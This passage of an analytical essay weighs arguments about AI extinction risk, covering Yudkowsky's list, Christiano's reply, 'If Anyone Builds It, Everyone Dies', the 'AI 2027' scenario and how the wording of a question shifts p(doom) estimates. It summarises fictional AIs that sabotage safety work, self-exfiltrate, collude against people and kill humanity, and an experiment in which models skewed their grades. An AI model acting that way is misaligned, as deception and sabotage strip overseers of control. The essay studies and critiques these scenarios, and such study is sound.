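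Yudkowsky argues that alignment researchers can't rely on trial and error, the usual way of solving hard technical problems. When an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, the first failure leaves nobody to try again, so alignment has to work on what he calls the "first critical try". Researchers can practise on weaker systems, but whatever they teach those systems must still hold in a far more capable one, and he expects that it won't. Training corrects a mistaken belief because it leads to wrong predictions, but in his view nothing corrects a goal that merely happened to fit the training cases. He concludes that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour.

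He also thinks developers can't avoid the danger by building only weak, safe systems, because somebody else will build a strong one within a couple of years. The leading developer would need its AI to perform a "pivotal act" that stops all the others. His usual example, which he says he doesn't advocate, is burning all GPUs, the chips that run AI. He thinks an AI capable of such an act would also be capable of killing everyone.

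All 43 items point towards failure, and few readers will have an answer to every one, but many of the items overlap. Yudkowsky argues in items 5, 7, 11 and 30 that no weak, safe AI could do the job, and items 5, 7 and 26 all use a scenario in which Facebook AI Research is about to destroy the world. Counting overlapping items as separate evidence can greatly inflate a reader's estimate of the risk. Suppose each item has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. A reader who starts at 5% and treats all 43 as independent will multiply the odds by about 2,500 and end up above 99%. If the items come down to eight independent points, the same reader should end up at about 18%.

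The list also leaves out reasons for hope, which add up in the same way. Ten independent approaches to alignment, each with a 10% chance of working, would give a 65% chance that at least one works. Yudkowsky's best answer is that the approaches aren't independent. Nobody knows how to give an AI a particular goal or check that it has that goal, and this problem alone might defeat nearly all the approaches.

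Yudkowsky explains in advance why people disagree with him. He describes optimists as "bright-eyed" youngsters who haven't yet met the real difficulties, and says safety researchers choose problems on which they can appear to succeed. He writes that anyone who thinks he demands perfect alignment "has failed at reading comprehension". He adds that nobody else had written such a list, and takes this as another sign that humanity is not on course to survive. Some of this may be true, but it encourages readers to discount objections before they hear them. He does concede that some of his analysis is bound to be mistaken, "though not necessarily in a hopeful direction".

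Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, answered Yudkowsky with 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He agreed that an AI catastrophe might well look like a sudden coup, and that no current plan was likely to work without a lot of revision. His main complaint was that Yudkowsky goes from saying that alignment must work on the first critical try to saying that nobody can learn anything from experiments before then. Christiano accepted only the first claim. He wrote that researchers can study small-scale versions of alignment failures, but that companies can also build valuable AI without solving alignment, so they won't be forced to solve it. He thought this made the problem much harder for institutions, but less so for scientists.

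Christiano also doubted that AI systems would hide their abilities until they could win. Developers constantly train them to do impressive things, so an AI that could invent deadly nanotechnology would come after others that had done something slightly less impressive. Those earlier systems could help with alignment research, and he expected people to be able to judge their proposals, because checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one. Yudkowsky denies that this holds when the solution comes from an AI that is cleverer than the people checking it and may be trying to fool them. Much of the disagreement about the odds depends on this point.

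The two men also use analogies differently. Yudkowsky treats human evolution as evidence, as the only known case in which a process like training produced general intelligence. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, yet people invented contraception. Christiano prefers to compare training to animal breeding, because breeders can choose the traits they want and watch the results. He thinks humans bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly, at least until they became far more capable than anyone alive. A commenter under his post instead compared training to a single human life, in which children reliably come to care about dogs and people but not door hinges. Any of these analogies can illustrate a point, but its strength as evidence depends on how closely the process it describes resembles AI training.

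Christiano admitted that he was mostly stating his disagreements without arguing for them, so his reply does little more to prove its points than Yudkowsky's list did. It was also less exciting to read, and *Linkpost*, a forum post recommending it, said that it "lacks the rhetorical oomph" of Yudkowsky's.

In the comments, Yudkowsky credited himself with quickly changing the tone of AI safety by being the first to say outright that everybody was dead. A researcher told him that the list had left them less worried, because they had expected such a post and were relieved to find no new obstacles in it. That is a reasonable response from someone who had already taken the arguments into account.

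### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their 2025 book for people who had read none of this. Some opponents treat it as the standard statement of the case. Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, wrote in an essay that the book comes closer than anything else to a canonical case for doom. A LessWrong user reproduced the essay in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*.

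The argument starts from how companies make AI. Engineers set up billions of numbers, and an automatic process adjusts these until the language model does well at predicting text and at other tasks. The engineers don't design the model's behaviour, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it will do, much as parents can't read a child's character from its DNA. The authors call such AI "grown, not crafted". According to Kraus, they also argue that training a system to succeed trains it to want things, in the sense in which a chess program wants to win. What it wants may not be what its makers intended, just as evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, and people now crave ice cream. The authors argue that a superintelligence with equally unplanned wants would have little use for humans, and they compare a war against it to cavalry from 1825 facing a modern army.

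*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that everyone will die if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding. The title leaves out both conditions.

The book makes much of this argument through parables. Alexander (2025), in *Book Review*, quotes one in which gods compete to make their species dominate the Earth. The god of the early hominids says it has nearly won. The others object that its creatures have no claws, armour or poison, and the redwood-god can't see where in the ape's body the rocket fuel will come from. The scene is funny and shows how observers could miss the importance of intelligence, but it relies on hindsight. Every doubter sounds foolish because readers know who won, and someone could write an equally good parable about a god whose boast came to nothing.

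Another set of stories concerns Mink, a chatbot whose makers train it to keep users chatting. In the simplest version, it becomes superintelligent and puts people in cages, where they must chat all day and express delight. In later versions, it replaces them with artificial partners, or comes to prefer strings of nonsense or angry conversations. Yudkowsky and Soares use these stories to argue that nobody could have predicted Mink's final tastes. They are still confident that such tastes would not be harmless, because they think almost any strange goal would leave no room for humans. That claim depends on instrumental convergence, which Grace and Thorstad attack.

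Three chapters tell the story of Sable, an AI that steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic, becomes a true superintelligence and covers the Earth with power plants. The authors offer it only as an example. Kraus objects that everyone except Sable is passive. The company does no real safety testing, intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's attacks, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague, although Sable could solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem still unsolved when the book came out, by the end of its training. The 2026 Hugging Face break-in made rogue AI agents a public scandal, which supports Kraus's view that people would notice more than they do in the story, but it also supports the authors' claim that companies may fail to contain their systems.

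The book's most disputed claim is that humanity gets only one try. In *More Was Possible*, Collier (2025) argued that this makes sense only if AI leaps suddenly from harmless to overwhelming, and complained that the book spends only two sentences on that idea. Yudkowsky answered that his arguments don't depend on a fast leap. Harms (2025), who works with the book's authors at MIRI but was speaking for himself, also defended it in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He pointed out that Sable can't improve itself much until humans have already lost control. He also compared the situation to detecting an asteroid late. Earlier space missions would have taught people a great deal, but they would still have only one chance to deflect it.

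In a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier withdrew her most extreme wording but maintained that the book's story needs a radical break between the first AGI and earlier systems. Harms is right that there can be a single critical try without such a break. But the chance of failing that try depends heavily on how closely earlier systems resembled the dangerous one, so the break still matters to anyone who claims that failure is nearly certain.

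Collier made another objection that is harder for the authors to answer. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that people would write AI by hand, and he already expected alien values and disaster. If he reaches the same conclusion whether AI is crafted or grown, then that conclusion can't depend much on AI being grown.

The newsletter Changing Lanes argued in its *Book Review* that the book never shows why a capable AI must come to want things, but later added some contrary evidence from an Anthropic experiment in which models graded transcripts. The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time when told that a negative grade would get the writer punished, and 3% of the time when told that a positive grade would. This looks like a preference for sparing the writer.

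### Certainty and the burden of proof

Yudkowsky and Soares put humanity's chance of survival at roughly 0.5–2% if someone builds superintelligence, according to readers' comments that Mowshowitz (2025) quotes in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*. Alexander, who admired much of their book, puts his own p(doom) below 25%. To reach a p(doom) of 98% through Carlsmith's six steps, a person would have to assign about 99.7% to each. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that events could unfold in many different ways and all lead to the same outcome. Having many routes does make the total probability higher than any single story suggests, but it doesn't make a step that every route shares more likely. Every route here requires that people fail to align the AI that could defeat them.

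The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism who puts the risk at 1–10%, pressed this point in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. He asked how anyone could be as confident as MIRI that current alignment work is insufficient when that work might include help from AI and extra time. Harms later conceded part of an earlier dispute with MacAskill, accepting in *Max Harms's Shortform* that an AI might be imperfectly aligned and still not seize power at every opportunity, so the type of misalignment matters.

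Bensinger told Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, that agreement on slowing AI and monitoring computing power mattered far more to MIRI than whether people put the risk at 20–50% or higher. Shlegeris agreed that these weaker claims mattered most for decisions, but said the book centred on a much stronger claim and, in his opinion, failed to justify it.

Both sides have a point, because forecasting a disaster takes stronger evidence than justifying a policy to prevent one. Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, finds it very strange that critics of a powerful new technology must make an airtight case that it is dangerous, while its builders needn't make one that it is a good idea. That is a good reason to demand more from the builders. A 5% chance that a bridge will fall is enough to justify closing it, but not enough to predict that everyone on it will die. *If Anyone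 Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes that kind of prediction in its title, so it needs the stronger evidence.

### Readers and converts

Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence* in August 2014, soon after it was published, and warned that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates praised the book the following year. The 2025 book reached number 8 in nonfiction on Apple Books and number 2 in the UK, according to Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. These ranks reflect its sales relative to other books at the time and don't show how many copies were sold.

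The endorsements are more careful than the title. Yoshua Bengio wrote that exploring "these possibilities" brings out critical risks, and the security expert Bruce Schneier called the book sober and readable, but neither comment implies that its writer expects extinction. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call and its parables often worked, but called it smug and a chore to read.

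Some readers report changing their minds. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies Review Part 2*, a blogger who calls himself cipher describes how the rest of the book won him over after he had attacked its opening pages as simplistic. Collier, who does not admire the book, thinks most people in AI safety probably chose the field because of Yudkowsky in one way or another, though she gives no data. Such accounts are weak evidence that the writing caused the change. Readers unmoved by a book rarely write about it, and those it persuades can't know what they would have come to believe anyway as AI improved. The survey at Soares's Harvard talk did record people's answers both before and after, but it tested the talk and not the book.

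MacAskill, by contrast, describes failing to persuade someone to start giving to AI safety, even though they took AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled the field's charitable funding. The person equated AI safety with stopping AI development, which they thought would never happen, and was annoyed to hear what they considered such a dumb idea. MacAskill guesses that Yudkowsky's article in *Time* was a big factor.

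## Does a detailed story make catastrophe seem likelier than it is?

Yudkowsky and Soares offer their story of Sable only as an example of how humanity might lose. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, five months before their book, gives a month-by-month account of what its writers call their best guess about the next few years. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, wrote it with Eli Lifland, a forecaster with an excellent record; Thomas Larsen, who had done research at MIRI; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote their text to make it more engaging.

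The story begins in mid-2025 with clumsy AI agents. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. In February 2027 China steals one of its models, Agent-2. A month later OpenBrain has a superhuman programmer, Agent-3, and runs 200,000 copies of it. By September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and treats the company's rules as an annoying constraint. Researchers notice that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves some of its safety work, as if it had been using its intelligence to sabotage that work. Someone leaks their memo about this to *The New York Times*. A committee of executives and officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival two months behind.

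Here the reader chooses an ending. In the "race" ending, which the AI Futures Project wrote first and considered more likely, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and by December 2027 this successor is superintelligent and a trusted adviser to the government. Robots build factories that build more robots. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace deal between their countries, which is really a bargain between the AIs at humanity's expense. In mid-2030 the AI that has replaced both of them releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, and drones hunt down the few survivors.

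In the AI Futures Project's "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain gives up its lead and goes back to models whose reasoning people can read. By April 2028 the company has built a superintelligence this way, but its researchers are unsure whether it is aligned, because AIs wrote most of the safety tests. The superintelligence turns out to be aligned, and humans stay in control.

### Why the authors wrote it as a story

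*AI 2027* says that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague. Writing down every step made its team notice questions they had skipped, and it lets others check later who was right. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and took comments from more than 100 readers. A shorter scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 correctly predicted sweeping controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs more than a year before ChatGPT. Alexander presented the new project as its sequel in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten.

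In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland gave another reason: readers find a scenario more pressing or real than an abstract argument, and are more likely to finish it. This is a good reason to write one, but also a reason to worry about its effect on people's estimates. If the same reasoning feels more real as a story, the difference comes from the format. The story could still bring someone closer to the truth if they had dismissed a sound argument because it was abstract.

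Lifland acknowledged that a specific forecast is less likely to come true than a vague one, and said the authors tried to be as plausible as they could at the level of detail they had chosen. They aimed to get the large things right, such as the speed of progress and whether the AIs end up misaligned, and filled in the rest knowing that much of it was unlikely. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals they assigned to their AI. Most readers probably remember the extinction of humanity, but he put the chance that misaligned AIs would kill all humans, even after winning, at less than 50%. He said that many of the authors had been close to 50% when they wrote the story.

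They included the happier ending partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were.

The story reached far more people than they expected. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that made a video version, says about a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and the various videos have had millions of views. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Yoshua Bengio recommended it, while noting that nobody can know the future. On 30 September 2026 Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee, and the AI Futures Project published his testimony. Nobody has measured how many of these readers changed their estimate of the risk, or by how much.

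### The date in the title

The authors published computer models alongside the story to explain why superhuman AI might arrive so soon. One of them extended a trend that the research nonprofit METR had measured in the length of coding tasks, counted in human working time, that AI can complete. This length had been doubling every few months. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal attacked the models at length. His essay, titotal (2025), *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected above all to a growth curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

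T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

If the length of tasks AI can do first doubles in four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, AI can do tasks of unlimited length after 40 months. This is true whether AI can currently do tasks that take an hour or only tasks that take a second, so today's measurements affect the answer much less than a reader would expect. Some speeding up is plausible, since an AI that could do everything people do would have no limit on task length, but the 10% was a guess.

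*The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal, praised the critique but defended using such models. Its author had already set the chance of this accelerating growth to about zero when trying out the code. Lifland accepted some of titotal's points and changed the model, but thought him too dismissive of this kind of work in general. He also told AXRP that the timing models mostly explained the authors' reasoning and had not generated the story. The story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. Someone who treated the model as independent support for 2027 was therefore counting some of the same judgement twice.

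Many readers also took 2027 for a firm prediction. It was the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the chance was 50%, were later. Someone who gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027 and a smaller chance in every other year has 2027 as the mode, but may well think that AGI will probably arrive after 2030. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) complains that newspapers compared the authors' old mode with a new median and so exaggerated how much later their forecasts had become. According to one headline in *The Guardian*, a leading expert had delayed the possible destruction of humanity.

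Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their forecasts somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI, which the AI Futures Project defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every mental task, was 2028 at publication and the end of 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. Then coding agents improved faster than either had expected, and in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) both made their medians about a year and a half earlier. In August 2026 the group moved its dates slightly earlier again and estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70–90% of the speed in the story. On a podcast that November, Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while his opponent, the researcher Ege Erdil, gave about 20% (Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026).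 By then Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027.

The August review of the story's predictions was mixed. The authors thought the chapter on coding in early 2026 had been very accurate, but the story's prediction that China would merge its AI companies into one national effort by mid-2026 had not come true. They considered their prediction about public attention to AI their biggest error. This is a good record overall for such a specific forecast, and it should raise a reader's confidence in the authors' judgement about the pace of AI. It is much weaker support for the ending, because AI could learn to program as quickly as they predicted without later deceiving its developers or killing anyone.

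### Why added detail can raise an estimate

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a conference on forecasting. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

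Both can't be right. Every possible future that contains an invasion and a suspension also contains a suspension, so for any two events

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Tversky and Kahneman published the result in their 1983 paper on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed event more probable than a less detailed event that includes it. The analysts who read about the invasion were given a reason for the break in relations. Those who read only about the break had to think of one themselves, and apparently many didn't think of a good one.

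The best-known example in the paper concerns Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. In one test, 85% of students thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Critics have suggested that people hear "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist", but Tversky and Kahneman had already tried a wording that ruled this out, and 57% still made the error. The error was much rarer when they asked for counts instead of percentages. Only 25% of people made it when asked how many men out of 100 had a certain illness and how many had it and were over 55, compared with 65% when asked for percentages.

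The analysts' forecasts are a better comparison for *AI 2027* than the Linda problem is, because the analysts knew their subject and each saw only one version of the question. A reader who finds the race ending more likely than the bare sentence "AI will kill nearly everyone in 2030" has made the same mistake as the analysts. The story adds a theft, a leaked memo, a close vote and a false peace, and each can only make the whole less likely. But the mistake doesn't show which estimate to correct. The analysts who read only about the suspension may have given estimates that were too low because they overlooked a possible invasion of Poland, and people who dismiss the bare sentence about AI may also have overlooked a way it could come true.

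Picturing an event can have a similar effect. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory, although neither group had learned anything about the election (Carroll, 1978). Derek Koehler reviewed many such studies in 1991 and concluded that explaining or imagining something usually makes people more confident that it is true. He proposed that people temporarily assume it is true to do the task, see the evidence from that point of view, and don't fully go back to their earlier one. Readers of *AI 2027* have to make a similar assumption, because they can't follow the plot without accepting for the time being that Agent-4 has the goals the story gives it.

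Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely. In a 1985 study, Steven Sherman and colleagues told students about an invented disease and asked some of them to imagine having it. This made the students think they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were easy to imagine, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely when the symptoms were hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver. AI takeover is much stranger than an inflamed liver, so a clumsy story about it might lower readers' estimates. Alexander's rewriting may have mattered because it made the story easier to imagine, and Lifland thinks the rewriting was probably a very large part of the story's success.

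Imagining a different outcome helps undo the effect. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that people who explained one outcome and then another made less biased predictions, unless the second outcome was implausible. The two endings of *AI 2027* might therefore protect readers from overconfidence. But the protection may be weak, because the authors had trouble writing a happy ending they found realistic and told readers that the other ending was more likely.

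### Support theory and the unpacking effect

In 1994 Tversky and Koehler offered a general account of such results, which they called support theory. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If s(A) is the support for a description A and s(B) is the support for its alternative B, the judged probability of A is

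P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A covers two separate possibilities, A₁ and A₂, then spelling them out tends to increase the support:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

The unpacking effect is the tendency to give an event a higher total probability when its possible causes are judged separately. In one study, Stanford students estimated the probability that a random death in the United States was due to natural causes, and their average was 58%. Other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes, and these added up to 73%. The estimate for unnatural causes also rose, from 32% to 53%, when students judged accidents, murders and other unnatural causes separately. Together, the separate estimates for all deaths added up to 126%.

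Suppose a reader starts with a support of 1 for "AI causes an existential catastrophe" and 9 for "it doesn't", which gives a p(doom) of 10%. The reader then sees an essay that describes an AI coup, an engineered plague, a war between automated armies and a slow loss of control over the economy. If the support for these four totals 3, the reader's p(doom) rises to 3 / (3 + 9), or 25%. Some of that rise may be a correction, if the reader had never thought of the slow loss of control. The rest comes only from dividing up a possibility the reader had already counted.

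Unpacking an event into specific examples doesn't always make people judge it more likely. Steven Sloman and colleagues showed in 2004 that unusual examples can make it seem less likely. A list that begins with self-replicating nanotechnology could make AI catastrophe sound less probable to most people than the word "catastrophe" alone.

No published experiment appears to have tested any of these effects with AI scenarios. The evidence comes from studies of elections, illnesses, diplomacy and deaths. A cheap test would compare three groups of readers: one given the race ending, one given the same reasoning without characters or dates, and one given an equally vivid story in which things go well.

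### Multiplying the steps

Reducing a story to its steps takes away most of its charm, and multiplication then gives the probability of the whole. Suppose a catastrophe requires ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

Most people would accept a claim that has an 80% chance of being true. A reader who accepts ten such claims in a row may finish the story thinking it likely, but if each claim has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has only about an 11% chance. At 95% per claim, the story's chance would be about 60%, so the result depends heavily on differences that are hard to notice while reading.

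Carlsmith's six premises are the most careful calculation of this kind for AI. In 2021 he gave them these probabilities, in order:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The two 40% figures are his probabilities that alignment is much harder than building something that only looks safe, and that the problem grows until humanity has lost all power. In 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10%. Small changes can move the result that far, since raising only these two figures to 60% brings it to about 12%. Among the report's reviewers, Thorstad estimated 0.00002% and Soares estimated above 77%, so dividing the question into steps had done little to bring their estimates together.

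### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks such calculations are biased towards low answers, and in 2016 he named the problem the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was a forecast by Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, and so about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination the next year.

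Yudkowsky mainly objects that people don't really imagine the earlier stages having happened. A candidate who has survived three stages that seemed likely to eliminate him is probably stronger than people thought, so his odds in the fourth should be higher. If Trump's chances at the six stages had been 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 90%, his overall chance would have been about 14%. The same reasoning applies to Carlsmith's fifth premise. By the time misaligned systems are seeking power in high-impact ways, companies have already deployed them and safety tests have failed. A world where that has happened is probably worse at handling AI than the present one seems to be, so it is less likely to stop the problem from growing.

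People also dislike giving any step a probability close to 100%, and the resulting error compounds over many steps. If each of ten steps deserves 99% and a cautious person gives each one 90%, the probability of all ten falls from about 90% to about 35%. By adding more steps, someone could make almost anything look improbable without ever giving a figure that seems unreasonable.

The remaining complaint is that a single chain of events leaves out other routes to catastrophe. Experimental evidence suggests that people neglect what a list omits. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with a branch for "all other problems". When they removed several major branches, the share of failures that people attributed to "all other problems" rose from about 8% to only 14%, when it should have risen to 47%. Readers of a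 single chain leading to catastrophe may neglect other chains just as badly.

These are good reasons to check a low answer, but they don't show that any particular answer is too low. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so Trump's victory alone can't prove that Silver's figure was wrong. Carlsmith also made each premise conditional and kept most of them broad, so that each covers many possible stories. Pessimists can also be accused of multiplying too many doubts. In a 2022 essay, Soares argued that survival needs many things to go right, while there are many ways to fail. If survival needs ten things, each with an 80% chance, humanity has an 11% chance of surviving and an 89% chance of disaster. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the answer is reversed because the writer treated survival, rather than catastrophe, as the outcome that needs a chain of events.

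### One story among many

The race ending of *AI 2027* will almost certainly not happen exactly as written. That is very little evidence about the chance of an AI catastrophe, which could happen in many other ways. If 200 mutually exclusive stories each had a probability of 0.1%, there would be a 20% chance that one of them came true. A critic who shows that China is unlikely to steal Agent-2 gives us reason to doubt this story, but little reason to doubt the others unless they also require a theft.

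A beginner who plays a grandmaster will almost certainly lose, although any particular sequence of losing moves is extremely improbable. The beginner can expect to lose without imagining a single move, because grandmasters nearly always beat beginners. A high estimate of AI risk needs a general reason of that kind, such as a strong argument that people won't be able to align a superintelligence. If that argument is weak, 200 stories won't make up for it, since they may all depend on the same doubtful assumption.

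People can survive in many ways too. Alignment may turn out to be easier than it looks, weaker AIs may help to solve it, governments may slow development after a frightening accident, or progress may stall for years. Lifland mentions the odder possibility that an AI which has already taken over might keep humans alive because doing so would take almost none of its resources. Spelling these out should raise estimates of survival, just as spelling out disasters lowers them. The reader whose p(doom) went from 10% to 25% had a support of 9 for survival. If unpacking also triples that support, to 27, the estimate goes back to 3 / (3 + 27), or 10%.

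Far fewer people have described survival in the detail that *AI 2027* gives to extinction. The authors offered thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed with the entries. Their own slowdown ending works only if a few months' delay is enough to solve alignment. They tried for some time to write one in which alignment could take longer, but couldn't make the politics believable. Such a future may be unlikely, or a treaty may just be harder to write convincingly than a plague. In July 2026 they tried again with *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 through slower research, more openness from AI companies and a wider spread of power among companies and countries.

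## How much do the numbers depend on how the question is asked?

A person's p(doom) can change while their beliefs about AI stay the same, because the term doesn't specify an outcome, a date or any assumptions. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and, if it does, an 80% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. If the question assumes superintelligence by 2040, their answer is 80%. If it doesn't, their answer is

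0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

or 40%, plus whatever risk they see from weaker or later systems. If they expect half of these catastrophes to leave people alive but permanently powerless, their figure for extinction is only 20%. An interviewer who hears 80% from one guest and 20% from another may be talking to two people who agree about everything.

The answer also depends on what people do about the risk. Someone might put the risk at 60% without an international treaty and 10% with one, and think the treaty has a 20% chance of being agreed. Their overall estimate is then 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 50%, though a campaigner for the treaty would probably quote the 60%.

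Published collections of estimates mix these quantities up. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that definitions of doom vary, but it lists Paul Christiano's estimate of 46% just below a sentence about extinction. That figure is his broader estimate of the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future by any means. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives Toby Ord's one in six as the probability of extinction by 2100, but Ord meant every kind of existential catastrophe over the next century, including those that people would survive.

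News reports drop conditions too. Evan Hubinger's estimate covered ten years, but the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) leaves out the time frame. Maxwell kept the ten years in her headline but changed "more than 10%" to "10%", and her summary adds the condition "without proper safeguards".

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview with the research director of the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, describes how much dates and definitions can matter. The institute brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. When asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of outcomes, which included AI halving the human population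 and greatly reducing wellbeing, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. The second pair of answers is much closer, but both the period and the outcomes had changed, so the figures can't show which change mattered more.

Defenders of p(doom) reply that "I'm worried about AI" is even vaguer, and that a loose number still separates a person at 50% from a person at 0.1%. That may be precise enough to start a conversation, but not to compare 10% with 30% or to average estimates from people who had different events in mind.

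### Percentages and odds

The largest known effect of wording on estimates of AI risk does not come from vague definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the institute's 2022 tournament for experts and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. For comparison, the institute also surveyed 912 college graduates online. The graduates' median estimates for human extinction by 2100 were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI.

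The institute then asked the same group again, using a different method. It gave people ten examples of events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. The median estimate was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

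Since 5% is 1 in 20 and 2% is 1 in 50, the estimates fell by factors of

15,000,000 / 20 = 750,000

30,000,000 / 50 = 600,000

No argument about AI in the communities' literature is likely to move a reader's estimate that far. The change from percentages to odds is an equivalence frame, so it should not affect people's answers on its own. But the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell from the result how much each contributed. The examples gave people new information about how rare some events are, and also gave them very small numbers to copy. Asking again may also have suggested that the first answers were wrong.

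To learn more, Karger's team removed the rarest examples and asked again. Several people then chose the lowest probability on the new list. Karger thought they might be very bad at judging small probabilities, or might only mean that the risk is very low. In the second case, "1 in 30 million" means "hardly any", and nobody should use it in a calculation.

Percentages can mislead in the other direction. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction. Asked whether that meant zero, she answered "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." Many people rarely use percentages below 1%, and someone unsure how to express a remote possibility may pick a small whole number.

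Examples can make an estimate more accurate. During the podcast, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, and he put the true figure at about 1 in 50,000. But stings and lightning strikes are similar in the ways that matter, and records exist for both, whereas the lightning figure doesn't help anyone estimate how hard it is to align a superintelligence.

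There is also a reason to distrust 1 in 30 million as a considered estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a person's argument implies a risk of 1 in 30 million. They are 99% sure the argument is sound, and would put the risk at 1% if it weren't. The chance that the argument is unsound and the catastrophe happens anyway is then 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, which is 3,000 times larger than the argument's figure. Very high estimates have the same problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.9%. If humanity would have an even chance of surviving if his argument were flawed, he can put the chance of a flaw at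 no more than 1 in 500.

Karger said in September 2024 that the institute had not yet repeated the odds test with experts or superforecasters, and no such test seems to have appeared since. The effect would probably be smaller in these groups, because most of the experts had settled views about AI before anyone asked them for a number, and superforecasters are used to working with small probabilities. But it could still be very large. The experts in the tournament gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI, and even a hundredfold drop would reduce that to 0.03%.

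Researchers can compare ways of asking by testing them on rare events with known frequencies. Karger described one such experiment, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some methods produce more accurate answers than others, but Karger didn't yet know whether the results would hold up.

### What AI researchers answer

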